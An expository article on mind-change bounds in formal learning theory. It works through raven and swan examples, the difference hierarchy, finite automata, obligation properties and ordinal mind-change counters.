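# Mind-change bounds: how many times a reliable method may have to reverse its verdict

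## Questions, evidence and changes of mind

Formal learning theory is a mathematical branch of epistemology that studies how an inquirer should get from observations to correct answers. For a given question, its practitioners set out the courses the evidence could take and work out which methods are sure to reach the truth on all of them. Such a method may give wrong answers at first. When the question is general and the evidence covers only particular cases, the inquirer has to commit to an answer that later observations may overturn. A mind-change bound is a limit on how many times the method can change its answer before settling on one for good.

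The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) distinguishes its subject from two others that are also called learning theory: the behaviourist psychology of learning, and the statistical theory of "probably approximately correct" generalizations, which is common in computer science. In its basic form, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam and the cognitive scientist Mark Gold in the 1960s, formal learning theory uses no probabilities. Evidence either contradicts a hypothesis or is consistent with it.

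### The setting

In the standard example, an ornithologist examines ravens one at a time to find out whether all ravens are black. An *evidence stream* is an infinite sequence of observations, here of black and nonblack ravens, and at any time she has seen only a finite initial part of the stream. Exactly one stream contains only black ravens.

Her *background assumptions* are the set of streams she takes to be possible. Schulte (2005), in *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference*, writes K for this set. In the raven example, K contains every sequence of black and nonblack birds. If she instead knew that any nonblack raven would appear among the first hundred, she could settle the question by looking at a hundred birds.

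A *question* is a list of rival answers, exactly one of which is correct on each stream in K. For example, "all ravens are black" is correct on the all-black stream, and "not all ravens are black" is correct on the rest. Strictly speaking, both answers are therefore about the ravens that are observed, so a nonblack raven that is never observed doesn't make "all ravens are black" incorrect.

A *method* assigns to each finite sequence of observations either one of the answers or the mark ?, which means "no answer for now". An inquirer may reach her answers by calculating probabilities or by following a rule of thumb, but her method is defined only by which answer she gives on which evidence.

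A method *converges in the limit* if, on every stream in K, its answer is correct from some stage on. Let ε be a stream, ε|m its first m observations and M the method. Then M converges in the limit if, for every ε in K, there is a stage n such that M(ε|m) is the answer correct on ε for all m ≥ n. Learning theorists call such a method reliable. The stage n may differ from stream to stream, and since the inquirer does not know which stream she is on, she may never know that she has passed it. William James put this as "no bell tolls". *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski* (Putnam 1965) describes the same predicament for a computing machine that prints a finite series of yeses and noes. The last one is correct, but nobody has a procedure for telling which one is the last. Someone who always trusts the latest printout makes finitely many mistakes and ends up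 right, without ever being sure of it.

### Three ornithologists

Suppose three ornithologists share these background assumptions. The generalizer answers "all ravens are black" once the first raven turns out to be black, and keeps that answer until a nonblack one appears. The skeptic asserts only what the evidence entails, so she gives no answer until she sees a nonblack raven, and then answers "not all ravens are black". The contrarian, having seen only black ravens, predicts that a nonblack one will appear.

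The skeptic never says anything false, but her method fails to converge. If all the ravens are black, she answers "?" forever, so she never reaches the correct answer. This objection does not depend on her being irrational or overlooking the uniformity of nature. It is consistent with her view that the next raven could be nonblack however many black ones came before.

The generalizer converges after changing her mind at most once. If every raven is black, she says so from the first bird onward. If some raven is not black, she corrects herself when it appears, and no later observation can refute her new answer.

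A contrarian who says "not all" forever fails on the all-black stream, just as the skeptic does, except that she keeps asserting a falsehood. To converge on that stream, she must switch to "all" at some point. Suppose she switches after ten black ravens and the eleventh is nonblack. She must then switch back to "not all", which makes two changes of mind. The same can happen however long she waits, because there is a possible stream that stays black until she switches and contains a nonblack raven immediately afterwards.

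| Evidence stream | Generalizer | Skeptic | Contrarian (gives in after ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only black ravens | 0 changes | never answers | 1 change |
| First raven nonblack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First nonblack raven in places 2 to 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First nonblack raven after place 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

No convergent method can guarantee fewer than one change of mind, the generalizer's maximum. If every raven she observes is black, an inquirer using such a method must eventually answer "all ravens are black", and a nonblack raven could still appear and force her to retract that answer.

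The table also shows the contrarian doing better than the generalizer on some streams. The worst case is still used to decide between them because comparing methods stream by stream yields no best convergent method for the raven question. On a stream of only black ravens, any convergent method settles on "all ravens are black" at some stage n. A second inquirer can withhold judgment until well after n and generalize only then. Whenever she has to change her mind, the first method requires a change too. If the first nonblack raven appears after n but before she generalizes, the first method requires a change and hers does not. Her method is therefore never worse and sometimes better, and a third inquirer who waits longer still can beat it in the same way. The series ends only with the skeptic, who does not converge. Schulte reports that, in general, a convergent method that no other beats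 in this sense exists only where the evidence is sure to entail the right answer eventually. Learning theorists therefore compare methods by the largest number of changes that any possible stream can force.

### Verifiable and refutable claims

The contrarian fails because finite evidence can prove only one answer to the raven question and refute only the other. A claim is *verifiable* if finite evidence entails it whenever it is true. "Some raven is not black" is verifiable because a nonblack raven eventually appears on any stream where the claim is true. A claim is *refutable* if finite evidence contradicts it whenever it is false. "All ravens are black" is refutable because a nonblack raven contradicts it. Neither claim has the other's property, since no finite number of black ravens proves that all are black or disproves that some are not. In general, a claim is verifiable exactly when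 its negation is refutable.

Some claims are both. "The first raven is black" is an example, since one observation proves it or disproves it.

Both terms are relative to the background assumptions. Refutability in this sense is more demanding than Karl Popper's falsifiability, which requires that a scientific statement be able to conflict with some conceivable observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "the first raven is black and some other raven is not". A nonblack first raven would contradict this claim, so it passes Popper's test. But on the all-black stream, the claim is false and no finite evidence contradicts it.

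The generalizer bets on the refutable answer, so if she is wrong, an observation will refute it. The contrarian bets on the verifiable answer, which no observation can refute, so if she is wrong, she has to abandon it while it is still consistent with everything she has observed.

### Salmon's complaint

Requiring a method to converge in the limit doesn't constrain its verdict at any particular stage. Wesley Salmon raised this point against his teacher Hans Reichenbach, who had defended estimating a probability by the frequency observed so far because such estimates are bound to approach the true value in the long run. Infinitely many less sensible rules also approach the true value. Schulte mentions one that puts the probability of heads at 1 for the first thousand tosses, however the coin lands, and uses the observed frequency afterwards.

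Any convergent method can be altered to give any answer on any one finite body of evidence, and if it is otherwise unchanged, it still converges, because convergence depends only on the answers from some stage on. By the standard of convergence alone, therefore, no answer to any finite body of evidence is a mistake. For example, a generalizer could predict a nonblack raven after seeing exactly three black ones, return to her old view at the fourth, and be just as reliable.

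The freak answer raises the inquirer's worst case from one change of mind to three. She switches from "all" to "not all" at the third raven and back at the fourth, and she has to switch again if a nonblack raven appears later. The argument against the contrarian applies to anyone like her. If a convergent method ever gives the answer "not all" on black ravens alone, some possible stream forces at least two changes. So as long as an inquirer sees only black ravens, she can stay within the bound of one change only by saying that all ravens are black or by withholding judgment.

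That constrains the short run but leaves the timing open. Someone who withholds until the millionth black raven and then generalizes also stays within the bound. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Schulte writes of "a complete prescription" for the short run, which is too strong, since by his own account a method with the best bound may still withhold. His 2005 paper settles the timing by adding a second aim, speed, which requires that no other convergent method converge at least as early on every stream and earlier on some. Together the two aims leave only the generalizer, in a version that answers even before the first bird.

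The argument is advice to an inquirer who wants the truth and wants to reverse her verdict no more often than she must. It doesn't make it more likely that all ravens are black, and it gives no reason to follow the advice to someone who doesn't mind reversals. To support the aim of avoiding them, Schulte cites Plato, who held in the *Meno* that true opinions are worth little if they do not stay, and Thomas Kuhn, who stressed how hard it is on scientists to change theories.

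### What counts as a change

A *mind change* occurs at a stage if the method gave a definite answer at the previous stage and does not give the same answer now. This is the usual definition, which *Mind Change Efficient Learning* (Luo and Schulte) adopts. On a yes-or-no question, such a change is a *reversal*. The term "mind change" is figurative, since a method is a function. Schulte (2001) acknowledges this in a footnote to *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry* but keeps the phrase for lack of an equally short alternative.

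Moving from ? to an answer therefore doesn't count as a change of mind. An inquirer who goes from "yes" to ? and then to "no" changes her mind once, when she gives up "yes". If she goes from "yes" to ? and back to "yes", that also counts as one change, although she ends where she began.

Some writers, including Jain and colleagues in the textbook section *Mind Change Complexity*, allow ? only before the first definite answer. This restriction doesn't affect the best attainable bound, because we can replace any method that returns to ? with one that repeats its last definite answer instead. The new method converges whenever the old one does and never needs more changes.

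A mind-change bound can depend on whether the method may withhold a verdict at the start. For example, if the claim is that the first raven is black, an inquirer who may withhold answers "?" until she sees the bird, then gives the correct verdict and never has to change her mind. An inquirer who must say yes or no before seeing it may guess wrong, so her worst case is one change. A bound is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the method may withhold.

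Withholding a verdict to avoid a retraction can delay the right answer. Schulte's 2001 paper shows this with a version of Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction, in which an inquirer knows that emeralds are either all green, or green up to some fixed date and blue from then on. A cautious inquirer waits until the date to answer and never has to retract. A bolder one says "all green" at once. She may have to retract on the date, but if the emeralds are all green she has been right from the first day. Schulte finds caution attractive if the date is tomorrow, but the wait may be too long if it is twenty years away. The raven question has no such date, so an inquirer can put off the risk of a change for as long as she likes, but she must take it eventually if she is to converge.

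Putnam's 1965 paper singled out the case in which some fixed number k of mind changes is enough for every input. Gold arrived at convergence in the limit independently and applied it to language learning in 1967. Barzdins and Freivalds, and also Case and Smith, applied limits on mind changes to machines that learn functions. *On the Role of Procrastination for Machine Learning* (Freivalds and Smith, 1992) extended these limits to ordinals, which include numbers beyond the finite ones. Kevin Kelly applied the count of mind changes to the preference for simple theories, and Luo and Schulte required a method to attain the best bound anew as evidence comes in.

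## Fixed bounds for yes-or-no questions

A method that starts from "all ravens are black" never has to reverse its verdict more than once. Other yes-or-no questions require two or more reversals, and for some no whole number is enough. To find the number for a given question, we show that every convergent method reverses at least that many times on some possible stream, and then describe a method that never reverses more often.

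The number of times a method may have to reverse its verdict depends on its starting verdict, so each bound in this section comes with one. A method must answer yes or no before the first observation, except where it is explicitly allowed to withhold a verdict.

### Forcing reversals

Suppose an ornithologist observes swans one at a time, each either white or black, and wants to know whether exactly two are black. An opponent who knows her method chooses each swan she sees. He starts with white swans. If he showed her nothing else, the claim would be false, so a convergent method must eventually answer no. Once she answers no, he shows her two black swans and goes back to white ones. If all the rest were white, the claim would be true, so she must eventually answer yes. Once she does, he shows her a third black swan. The claim is now false whatever comes later, so she must eventually return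 to no.

Her verdicts have gone from no to yes and back to no, so she has reversed at least twice. If she had started from yes, the white swans at the beginning would have added a third reversal.

The argument proves that the inquirer reverses her verdict twice on one of the streams she considers possible. The opponent is only a way of finding that stream. Since a method is a function from finite evidence to verdicts, he could work out all her answers beforehand and write down the whole sequence of swans before she sees the first, so the argument doesn't require a world that reacts to her.

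His plan works for any claim that lets him force a long enough list of alternating verdicts. We say he can force the verdict yes from evidence e if the claim is true on some possible stream that continues e. He can force a longer list that begins with yes if he can also force the rest of the list from every later stage of that stream. The condition has to hold at every later stage because some methods take much longer than others to reach a verdict, and he must still be able to force the next one when they do. The definition for lists that begin with no is the same, except that the claim must be false on the stream.

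If an adversary who chooses the observations can force a list of n + 1 alternating verdicts, starting with no observations, then every convergent method reverses at least n times on some stream, and at least n + 1 times if its starting verdict differs from the first on the list. For "exactly two swans are black", the longest list is no, yes, no. The adversary cannot extend it, because the claim stays false once a third black swan appears.

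Alexander (2014), in *Guessing, Mind-changing, and the Second Ambiguous Class*, uses the same construction to show that some claims cannot be decided in the limit by any method. If the opponent always has another move, he can alternate forever, and the method never settles on the resulting stream.

### A method that attains the bound

The ornithologist can limit herself to two reversals by tracking two verifiable claims, "at least two swans are black" and "at least three swans are black". Exactly two are black when the first claim is true and the second is false. She answers no until she has seen two black swans, yes until she has seen a third, and no from then on.

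The general recipe uses verifiable claims V₁, V₂, …, Vₙ, each of which entails the one before it. Suppose the claim in question, H, has the form

H = V₁ but not (V₂ but not (V₃ but not … Vₙ)).

The V's are nested, so whether H is true depends only on how many of them are true. H is false if none is true, true if only V₁ is, false if only V₁ and V₂ are, and in general true exactly when an odd number of the V's are true.

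The method counts how many of the V's the evidence so far entails, and answers yes when the count is odd. The count never falls, since later observations cannot undo an entailment, and it never exceeds n. On every stream it settles on the number of true V's, because finite evidence eventually entails each true V and never entails a false one. The method therefore converges and reverses at most n times. It starts from no, unless the background assumptions already entail V₁. If a single observation verifies two more of the V's, the count rises by two and the verdict stays the same, so the maximum number of remaining reversals falls by two.

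Every claim with a fixed bound has this form. Suppose a method starts from no and decides a claim with at most n reversals. Let Vₖ be the statement that the method reverses at least k times on the given stream. Each Vₖ is verifiable, because the k-th reversal happens after finitely many observations, and each entails the one before. Since the method starts from no and ends on the correct verdict, it reverses an odd number of times exactly when the claim is true. The claim is therefore V₁ but not (V₂ but not …), with n nested parts.

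Alexander proves this equivalence for claims about infinite sequences of numbers. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (Namachivayam, 2026) proves it without requiring evidence to arrive one item at a time in a single order. In that setting, each piece of evidence is the set of worlds it leaves possible, and the verdict depends only on which piece the inquirer holds.

### The finite levels of the difference hierarchy

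The *difference hierarchy* ranks claims by the number of nested verifiable claims needed to build them. Level 1 contains the verifiable claims. Level 2 contains claims formed by subtracting one verifiable claim from another, such as "exactly two swans are black". These are the same as the conjunctions of a verifiable claim and a refutable one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "verirefutable", a word it takes from Genin and Kelly. By Alexander's theorem for the finite levels, a claim can be decided with at most n reversals exactly when the claim or its negation is at level n. The method starts from no if the claim is at level n, and from yes if its negation is.

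| Claim | Best bound starting from no | Best bound starting from yes |
|---|---|---|
| Some raven is not black (verifiable) | 1 | 2 |
| All ravens are black (refutable) | 2 | 1 |
| Exactly two swans are black | 2 | 3 |
| The number of black swans is not two | 3 | 2 |

Every whole number occurs as a bound. For a given n, let Vₖ be "at least k swans are black" for k from 1 to n, and nest these claims as above. With n = 5, the resulting claim is that exactly one, exactly three, or at least five swans are black. Each time the method's verdict is correct for the black swans shown so far, the opponent shows another, up to five. This forces at least five reversals from a method that starts from no, and the counting method never makes more than five.

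Finkel and Lecomte (2024), in *Wadge degrees of $\Delta_2^0$ omega-powers*, study the claim that a sequence of 0s and 1s contains either no 1 or at least two, which is closely related to the two-swan claim. They show that this claim is not at level 2, although its negation, "exactly one 1", is. If it were, it would be the conjunction of a verifiable claim and a refutable one. The refutable part could never be false, because any finite sequence can continue with two more 1s, which would make the whole claim true. The whole claim would then be verifiable, but it isn't, because no finite run of 0s rules out a single 1 later on. A method with only two reversals must therefore start from yes.

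For some claims, yes and no are equally good starting verdicts. One example is the claim that the first raven is black if and only if all the later ones are. If the first raven is black, the remaining question is whether all later ravens are black, and the best starting verdict is yes. If it is not black, the remaining question is whether some later raven is not black, and the best starting verdict is no. An inquirer who must answer before seeing the first raven can start with either verdict, and the best she can guarantee is at most two reversals. If she may withhold her verdict until she has seen it, she can guarantee at most one. Finkel and Lecomte include separate classes for such mixtures, in which finite evidence decides whether the remaining question belongs to a given level or to its negations.

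Namachivayam gives an example in which Alice has agreed to keep assets of a certain value in an account as collateral, and Bob can check at every time step whether they suffice. Suppose Bob sees that they suffice at first, and then considers the claim that the account will fall short at most k times and will suffice from some point on. He starts with yes, changes to no at each shortfall and changes back to yes at each recovery, which makes 2k reversals for k shortfalls. One more shortfall makes the claim permanently false and adds a final reversal, so his bound is 2k + 1, or five if two shortfalls are permitted.

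Without a limit on the number of shortfalls, the claim that the account will suffice from some point on has no bound. Whenever Bob says yes the balance could fall, and whenever he says no it could recover, so no method decides the claim in the limit. Namachivayam argues that Bob may still come to know it. If he tolerates five reversals and the account falls short only once, he settles on yes for the claim that permits two shortfalls, which entails the unlimited claim. But if the account falls short three times and then recovers permanently, he settles on no for the claim he is testing, which gives him no knowledge of the unlimited claim even though it is true.

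### Combining verifiable claims

A claim may not be stated in nested form. Alexander remarks that a claim has a finite bound exactly when it is a finite Boolean combination of verifiable claims, meaning it can be built from finitely many of them using "and", "or" and "not". Every claim with a finite bound qualifies because its nested form is such a combination.

Conversely, suppose a claim is any Boolean combination of k verifiable claims. A method can treat each of the k claims as false until the evidence entails it, and calculate its verdict on the combination from those truth values. Each value changes from false to true at most once, so the verdict changes at most k times.

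The best bound may be lower than k. "A black swan or a green swan will appear" has two verifiable parts, but a method that starts at no needs only one reversal, because the first bird of either colour proves the claim. For "A black swan or a green swan will appear, but not both", the method needs two. The nested form of this claim is "at least one of the two colours appears" but not "both appear".

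*Query Order*, by Hemaspaandra, Hempel and Wechsung, describes a recipe for finding the nested form. The paper is about algorithms that make k yes-or-no queries to problems in NP, the class of problems whose yes answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. The argument also applies to verifiable claims.

At least one path leads to each pattern of k answers from the all-"no" pattern by changing one "no" to "yes" at a time. A pattern's label is the largest number of times the verdict changes along any such path. In the two-colour example, the patterns with one "yes" have label 1 and the pattern with two has label 2. Let Vᵢ be the claim that, for some pattern labelled i, all the queries answered "yes" in that pattern are true. These claims are nested. Subtracting them in turn gives back the original claim if the verdict on the all-"no" pattern is "reject", and its negation if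 that verdict is "accept".

### When the bound is used up

Suppose an inquirer's method has a bound of n and has just reversed for the n-th time. Given her background assumptions, her evidence now entails her verdict. If the other verdict were correct on some possible stream that continues her evidence, her method would have to reverse again to converge on that stream, which would exceed the bound. In the raven case, the bird that makes the generalizer use her one reversal also proves her new answer.

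Someone who knows that Putnam's machine changes its answer at most four times can be sure of its answer after the fourth change, even if she sees only the printouts.

The bound doesn't make any verdict final before the last permitted change, though the evidence may already have settled the question. In the example of the first raven and the later ones, an inquirer who starts from yes and sees a black raven followed by a nonblack one changes to no. She is then certain of her answer, with one of her two reversals unused, because the evidence entails it. She could not have learned this by counting reversals.

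On many streams the inquirer never uses up the bound. If exactly two swans are black, the ornithologist answers yes after the second and never changes her answer again. She is right, but she is never certain because she always has one reversal left. An even number of reversals brings a method back to its starting verdict and an odd number leaves it on the opposite one, so a method with a fixed start can use up its bound on only one of the two verdicts. That verdict is no for "exactly two", and also for Bob, who starts from yes and has an odd bound. He can become certain that Alice's account has failed the test, but not that it has passed.

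The certainty also depends on the background assumptions. Suppose someone tells the ornithologist that at most three swans are black, and she wants to know whether the number is odd. She starts with "no", reverses at each black swan, and is certain of "yes" after the third. If a fourth black swan then appears, the assumption was false, and the bound based on it no longer guarantees her verdict.

### Specifications checked by a finite automaton

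In one large family of cases, a mechanical calculation gives the bound. Engineers often specify how a system should behave as a condition on the infinite sequence of events in its log, and check that condition with a finite automaton. A deterministic automaton has finitely many states and starts in one of them. Each event moves it to a next state that depends only on the event and the current state.

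A *strongly connected component* is a largest possible set of states in which a path leads from each state to every other. A run that leaves a component can never return, because the states on a path back would belong to the same component. An automaton is *weak* if within each component either all states are accepting or all are rejecting. There are finitely many components, so every run eventually stays in one, and the automaton accepts the sequence if the states in that component are accepting. Jahn, Kufleitner and Lauser (2011), in *Regular Ideal Languages and Their Boolean Combinations*, note that a run of a weak automaton switches between accepting and rejecting states only a bounded number of times.

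Bob's claim with one permitted shortfall has a weak automaton with four states, each of which is a component by itself:

| State | Verdict | Next state if the assets suffice | Next state if they fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: never short so far | yes | A | B |
| B: short for the first time | no | C | B |
| C: recovered | yes | C | D |
| D: short for the second time | no | D | D |

If Bob always gives the verdict of the current state, he converges. The longest path runs through A, B, C and D, with the verdicts yes, no, yes, no, so he changes his verdict at most three times. This agrees with the formula 2k + 1 for k = 1. No convergent method starting from yes can guarantee fewer changes, because each state has an event that leaves the automaton in the same state. An opponent can repeat that event until the method gives the state's verdict, and then move to the next state.

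In a larger automaton the calculation runs backwards from the components that no run can leave. A component with no cycle is a single state that a run passes through once. Its label makes no difference to which sequences the automaton accepts, so we leave it out, and the method keeps its previous verdict while passing through. For each remaining component C, let r(C) be the largest number of reversals still to come. If no other remaining component can be reached from C, then r(C) = 0. Otherwise r(C) is the largest value, over all remaining components D that can be reached from C, of

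- r(D), if C and D have the same verdict;
- r(D) + 1, if they have different verdicts.

If the initial state lies in a remaining component, the bound is that component's r when the method starts with the component's verdict, and one more when it starts with the opposite verdict. If a run only passes through the initial state, we assign that state each verdict in turn, apply the same rule, and keep the smaller result. Any two weak automata for the same specification give the same number, because it equals the number of reversals an opponent can force.

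### Why finite-state specifications have a fixed bound or none

Some specifications have no weak automaton. One example is the claim that Alice's account will suffice from some point on, however many shortfalls come first. An automaton for this claim needs only two states, which record whether the account suffices now. Since each state leads to the other, they form a single component that contains both verdicts.

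This is the only way a finite-state specification can lack a fixed bound. In general, whether an automaton accepts a run depends on which states the run visits infinitely often. Suppose that within one component a run could circle forever either in a way that makes the specification true or in a way that makes it false. An opponent could then move the automaton to the other circuit each time the method's verdict came to match the current one, so no method would decide the specification in the limit. If no component allows both, each has a single verdict and the automaton can be treated as weak. With the right starting verdict, the number of reversals is then smaller than the number of components. So if any method decides a finite-state specification in the limit, some method does so with a fixed bound.

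Finkel and Lecomte state the same fact in topological terms. A finite-state set of sequences belongs to the class Δ⁰₂ exactly when it is at a finite level of the difference hierarchy. As Alexander explains, William Wadge proved that the sets in Δ⁰₂ are exactly those that some method decides in the limit. The difference hierarchy also has infinite levels, but every finite-state set in them is already at a finite level.

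The result assumes that every sequence of events is possible, and it can fail when background assumptions exclude some. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which an inquirer knows that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. She can answer with the colour of the last swan she saw, which takes only two states, and she converges because the colour eventually stops changing. But an opponent can make the colour change any number of times first, so no fixed bound exists. The proof above fails here because her assumptions exclude a stream that alternates forever, although no finite part of that stream contradicts them. The proof still works if a finite automaton can recognise every excluded stream at some finite stage.

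Ludwig Staiger and Klaus Wagner arrived at the specifications with a fixed bound by a different route in 1974. In a Staiger-Wagner automaton, acceptance depends only on which states the run visits. That set can only grow, and in an automaton with m states it grows at most m − 1 times after the start, so a verdict based on it changes at most m − 1 times. Jahn and colleagues cite the classical theorem that deterministic automata of this type recognise exactly the finite-state specifications that are Boolean combinations of verifiable claims. Deterministic weak automata recognise the same specifications. *An Effective Decision Procedure for Linear Arithmetic with Integer and Real Variables* credits Maler and Staiger with showing this explicitly in 1997.

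In 1979 Wagner ranked all finite-state specifications, including those that no method decides in the limit. The lowest part of his hierarchy consists of the finite levels of the difference hierarchy, their negations, and mixtures in which an early observation determines which of the two applies. Finkel and Lecomte construct finite-state examples for every finite level and its negations.

For specifications above that part, counting moves between components is not enough. *A Robust Measure on FDFAs Following Duo-Normalized Acceptance* (2023) describes chains of sets of states in which each set is contained in the next, a run can circle through each set forever, and the sets alternate between accepting and rejecting. The unlimited collateral claim has a chain of length two, because staying in the "sufficient" state is accepted and circling between "sufficient" and "short" is rejected. In a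 weak automaton, a chain has at most one member, because all the states of a component have the same verdict. According to *An Effective Extension of the Wagner Hierarchy to Blind Counter Automata* (2010), Wagner also showed that a specification's exact place in the hierarchy can be computed from its automaton.

### Obligation properties and runtime monitors

Computer scientists who verify programs have their own names for these classes. Manna and Pnueli's *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* classifies conditions on infinite sequences in four ways: by formal languages, topology, temporal logic and automata. Its "safety" properties are the refutable ones, whether or not a violation would be dangerous, and its "guarantee" properties are the verifiable ones. An "obligation" property is a combination of finitely many safety and guarantee properties using "and" and "or". Allowing "not" would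 add nothing, because the negation of a safety property is a guarantee property and vice versa. The obligation properties are therefore exactly the claims with a fixed bound on reversals. The unlimited collateral claim is what Manna and Pnueli call a "persistence" property, and it is not an obligation property.

Spot, a library for automata on infinite sequences, has a function that takes a temporal logic formula and returns a letter for its class, such as O for obligation. Spot's *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli* explains that the obligation class includes the safety (S) and guarantee (G) classes, so those letters also mean that a fixed bound exists. The user still has to get the bound itself from the automaton.

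A *runtime monitor* is a program that checks a running system against a specification. In the standard design, it reports "true" or "false" only once the log entails that answer and is otherwise inconclusive, like the skeptical ornithologist. For "exactly two swans are black", such a monitor is inconclusive until a third black swan appears, then reports "false", and it can never report "true".

A property is usually called *monitorable* if every finite log has some continuation that would settle for good whether the property holds. Every claim with a fixed bound is monitorable. Because a method with a fixed bound can reverse only so many times, any finite log has a continuation on which the method makes as many further reversals as it can. After the last of these, no continuation can make it reverse again, so the evidence entails its verdict.

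The converse fails. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2010) prove that the obligation properties are a strict subset of the monitorable ones. For example, suppose Alice may close her account, and the specification is "the account is eventually closed, or its balance is sufficient from some point on". She could close the account at any time, which would satisfy the specification, so it is monitorable. But if she never closes it, the balance can keep falling short and recovering forever, and no method is sure to converge.

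## Ordinal bounds, where the number is set as evidence arrives

Some questions have no bound that can be fixed in advance, but an inquirer can limit her remaining mind changes once she has seen some evidence. The standard example is COINIT, the class of sets Lᵢ, where Lᵢ contains every whole number from i upward. L₀ contains every whole number, and L₅ contains 5, 6, 7 and so on. The inquirer knows that her target is one of these sets and wants to find out which. She sees only its members, one at a time, in any order and possibly with repetitions, and every member eventually appears.

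Luo and Schulte describe a simple method for this problem. The inquirer answers ? until she sees a number, and from then on she answers Lₘ, where m is the smallest number she has seen so far. She converges because the smallest member of the target eventually appears. If the first number she sees is n, she changes her mind at most n times, because her answer changes only when a smaller number appears.

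No limit on the number of changes can be guaranteed before the first number arrives. Suppose someone claims that a convergent method never needs more than 100 changes. An opponent can show the inquirer members of L₁₀₁ until she answers L₁₀₁. Everything she has seen also belongs to L₁₀₀, so he can then show her members of L₁₀₀ until she answers L₁₀₀. He continues this way down to L₀, which forces 101 changes. If the first number he shows her is m, the same strategy forces m changes, so Luo and Schulte's method has the best possible limit after the first number.

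COINIT has infinitely many possible answers, but yes-or-no questions can behave the same way. If the inquirer only wants to know whether the target's smallest member is even, the opponent can use the same plan, and each step down forces a reversal.

### Ordinals up to ω²

To describe such cases, we need numbers that continue past the finite ones. An *ordinal* is a number for a position in a well-ordered list, meaning one where every nonempty collection of items has an earliest member. The finite ordinals are 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first ordinal after all of them is ω, followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on. The first after all of those is ω·2, and continuing the same way gives ω·3, ω·4 and so on. The first ordinal after every ω·n, for finite n, is ω².

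Every ordinal below ω² has the form ω·a + b, where a and b are whole numbers. To compare two of them, we compare the a's first, and the b's only if the a's are equal. For example, ω·2 + 3 is greater than ω + 1,000,000.

In *Feasible Iteration of Feasible Learning Functionals*, Case, Kötzing and Paddock picture ω·2 as two copies of the whole numbers laid end to end, and ω² as ω copies. The order of the pieces matters. Putting one extra item after all the whole numbers gives ω+1, but putting it in front gives a list with the same structure as 0, 1, 2, …, so 1+ω equals ω. Similarly, 2·ω is an endless row of pairs, which is again ω, whereas ω·2 is longer.

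Every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps, even though we can climb from 0 forever without reaching ω. The first step down from ω lands on a whole number, which can be as large as we like, but only finitely many steps can follow it. Below ω², each ordinal has the form ω·a + b, where a and b are whole numbers. As we descend, a can fall only finitely many times, and b can fall only finitely many times while a stays the same. In general, an infinite descending sequence would be a collection of ordinals with no earliest member in the ordering, which a well-ordered list does not allow.

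### The mind-change counter

A *mind-change counter* for a method M assigns an ordinal c(e) to each finite sequence of observations e that the background assumptions allow. Let e⁻ be e without its last observation. The counter must satisfy two conditions:

- c(e) ≤ c(e⁻) for every e;
- c(e) < c(e⁻) whenever M changes its mind at e.

The method has *mind-change bound* α if it converges in the limit and has a counter that starts at α, before any observation.

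With any such counter, the method changes its mind only finitely often. If it changed its mind infinitely often on some stream, the counter would fall infinitely often without ever rising, which would give an infinite descending sequence of ordinals, which cannot exist. *Inductive Inference and Constructive Ordinals* (Ambainis 1997) gives this proof for learning machines.

Luo and Schulte's definition includes only the second condition, but the proof requires both. If the counter could rise between mind changes, a method that changes its mind only at even-numbered observations could have a counter that alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and the bound would not limit the number of mind changes.

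For Luo and Schulte's method on COINIT, the counter starts at ω, falls to the first number that appears, and from then on equals the smallest number seen so far. The method therefore has bound ω. The first fall happens without a change of mind, because the inquirer only moves from ? to an answer. If she had to name a set before seeing anything, her first guess might be wrong, but her bound would still be ω, because correcting the guess would lower the counter from ω to a whole number.

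### What the bounds from ω to ω² mean

Suppose the ornithologist again wants to know whether the number of black swans is odd. She starts with "no" and reverses her verdict each time she sees one. Without further assumptions there may be infinitely many black swans, so suppose that some wear numbered rings. The number on a ring is the maximum number of unringed black swans that can appear before the next ringed one, or from then on if there is no next ringed one. The bound on her reversals then depends on what else she knows.

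**ω.** She knows that the first black swan will wear a ring and that no later one will. Her counter stays at ω until that swan appears. If its ring has the number 3, the counter falls to 3, and at most three more reversals can follow. A bound of ω means that the first change, at the latest, sets a limit on how many more can follow.

In the **ω+1** example, she knows that the first black swan will have no ring and that the second, if there is one, will wear the only ring. She reverses once without learning how many more reversals to expect, and the second black swan then fixes the number. Case and colleagues describe counting down from ω+1 in much the same way, as one step followed by a decision about how many more to allow.

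A bound of ω would not be enough here. The opponent shows white swans until she answers no. He then shows an unringed black swan, followed by white ones until she answers yes. A counter that started at ω would now be at some whole number k. Next he shows a black swan with the number k on its ring, then k unringed black swans, waiting after each black swan until she gives the correct verdict. That forces k+1 further reversals, one more than the counter permits.

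An extra reversal at the end would have left her bound at ω. If one more black swan could appear than the ring allows, she would add one to the number on the ring. The equation 1+ω = ω expresses this, with the extra step written first because a counter runs downward and its last steps are the smallest ordinals.

**ω·2.** The first black swan wears a numbered ring, and one later swan may wear another. The first number limits the reversals until a second ring appears, if one does. The second number then limits all later reversals. The ornithologist therefore has to set a limit at most twice.

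**ω².** The first black swan wears a special ring marked with the maximum number of ordinary ringed swans that can follow. No unringed black swan can appear before the first ordinary ringed one. If the special ring has the number 2, the ornithologist is in the same position as someone who starts with bound ω·2. At her first reversal, she learns how many times she may have to set a number, but not what any of those numbers will be.

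The table follows one counter for each bound. Every arrow is a black swan and therefore a reversal.

| Bound | Black swans, in order | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| ω | ring 3, then three unringed | ω → 3 → 2 → 1 → 0 |
| ω+1 | unringed, ring 3, then three unringed | ω+1 → ω → 3 → 2 → 1 → 0 |
| ω·2 | ring 2, two unringed, ring 1, unringed | ω·2 → ω+2 → ω+1 → ω → 1 → 0 |
| ω² | special ring 2, ring 4, unringed, ring 1, unringed | ω² → ω·2 → ω+4 → ω+3 → 1 → 0 |

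In the last row, the previous ring allowed four unringed swans, but a new ring appears after one. The counter drops from ω+3 to 1, and the three unused reversals are lost.

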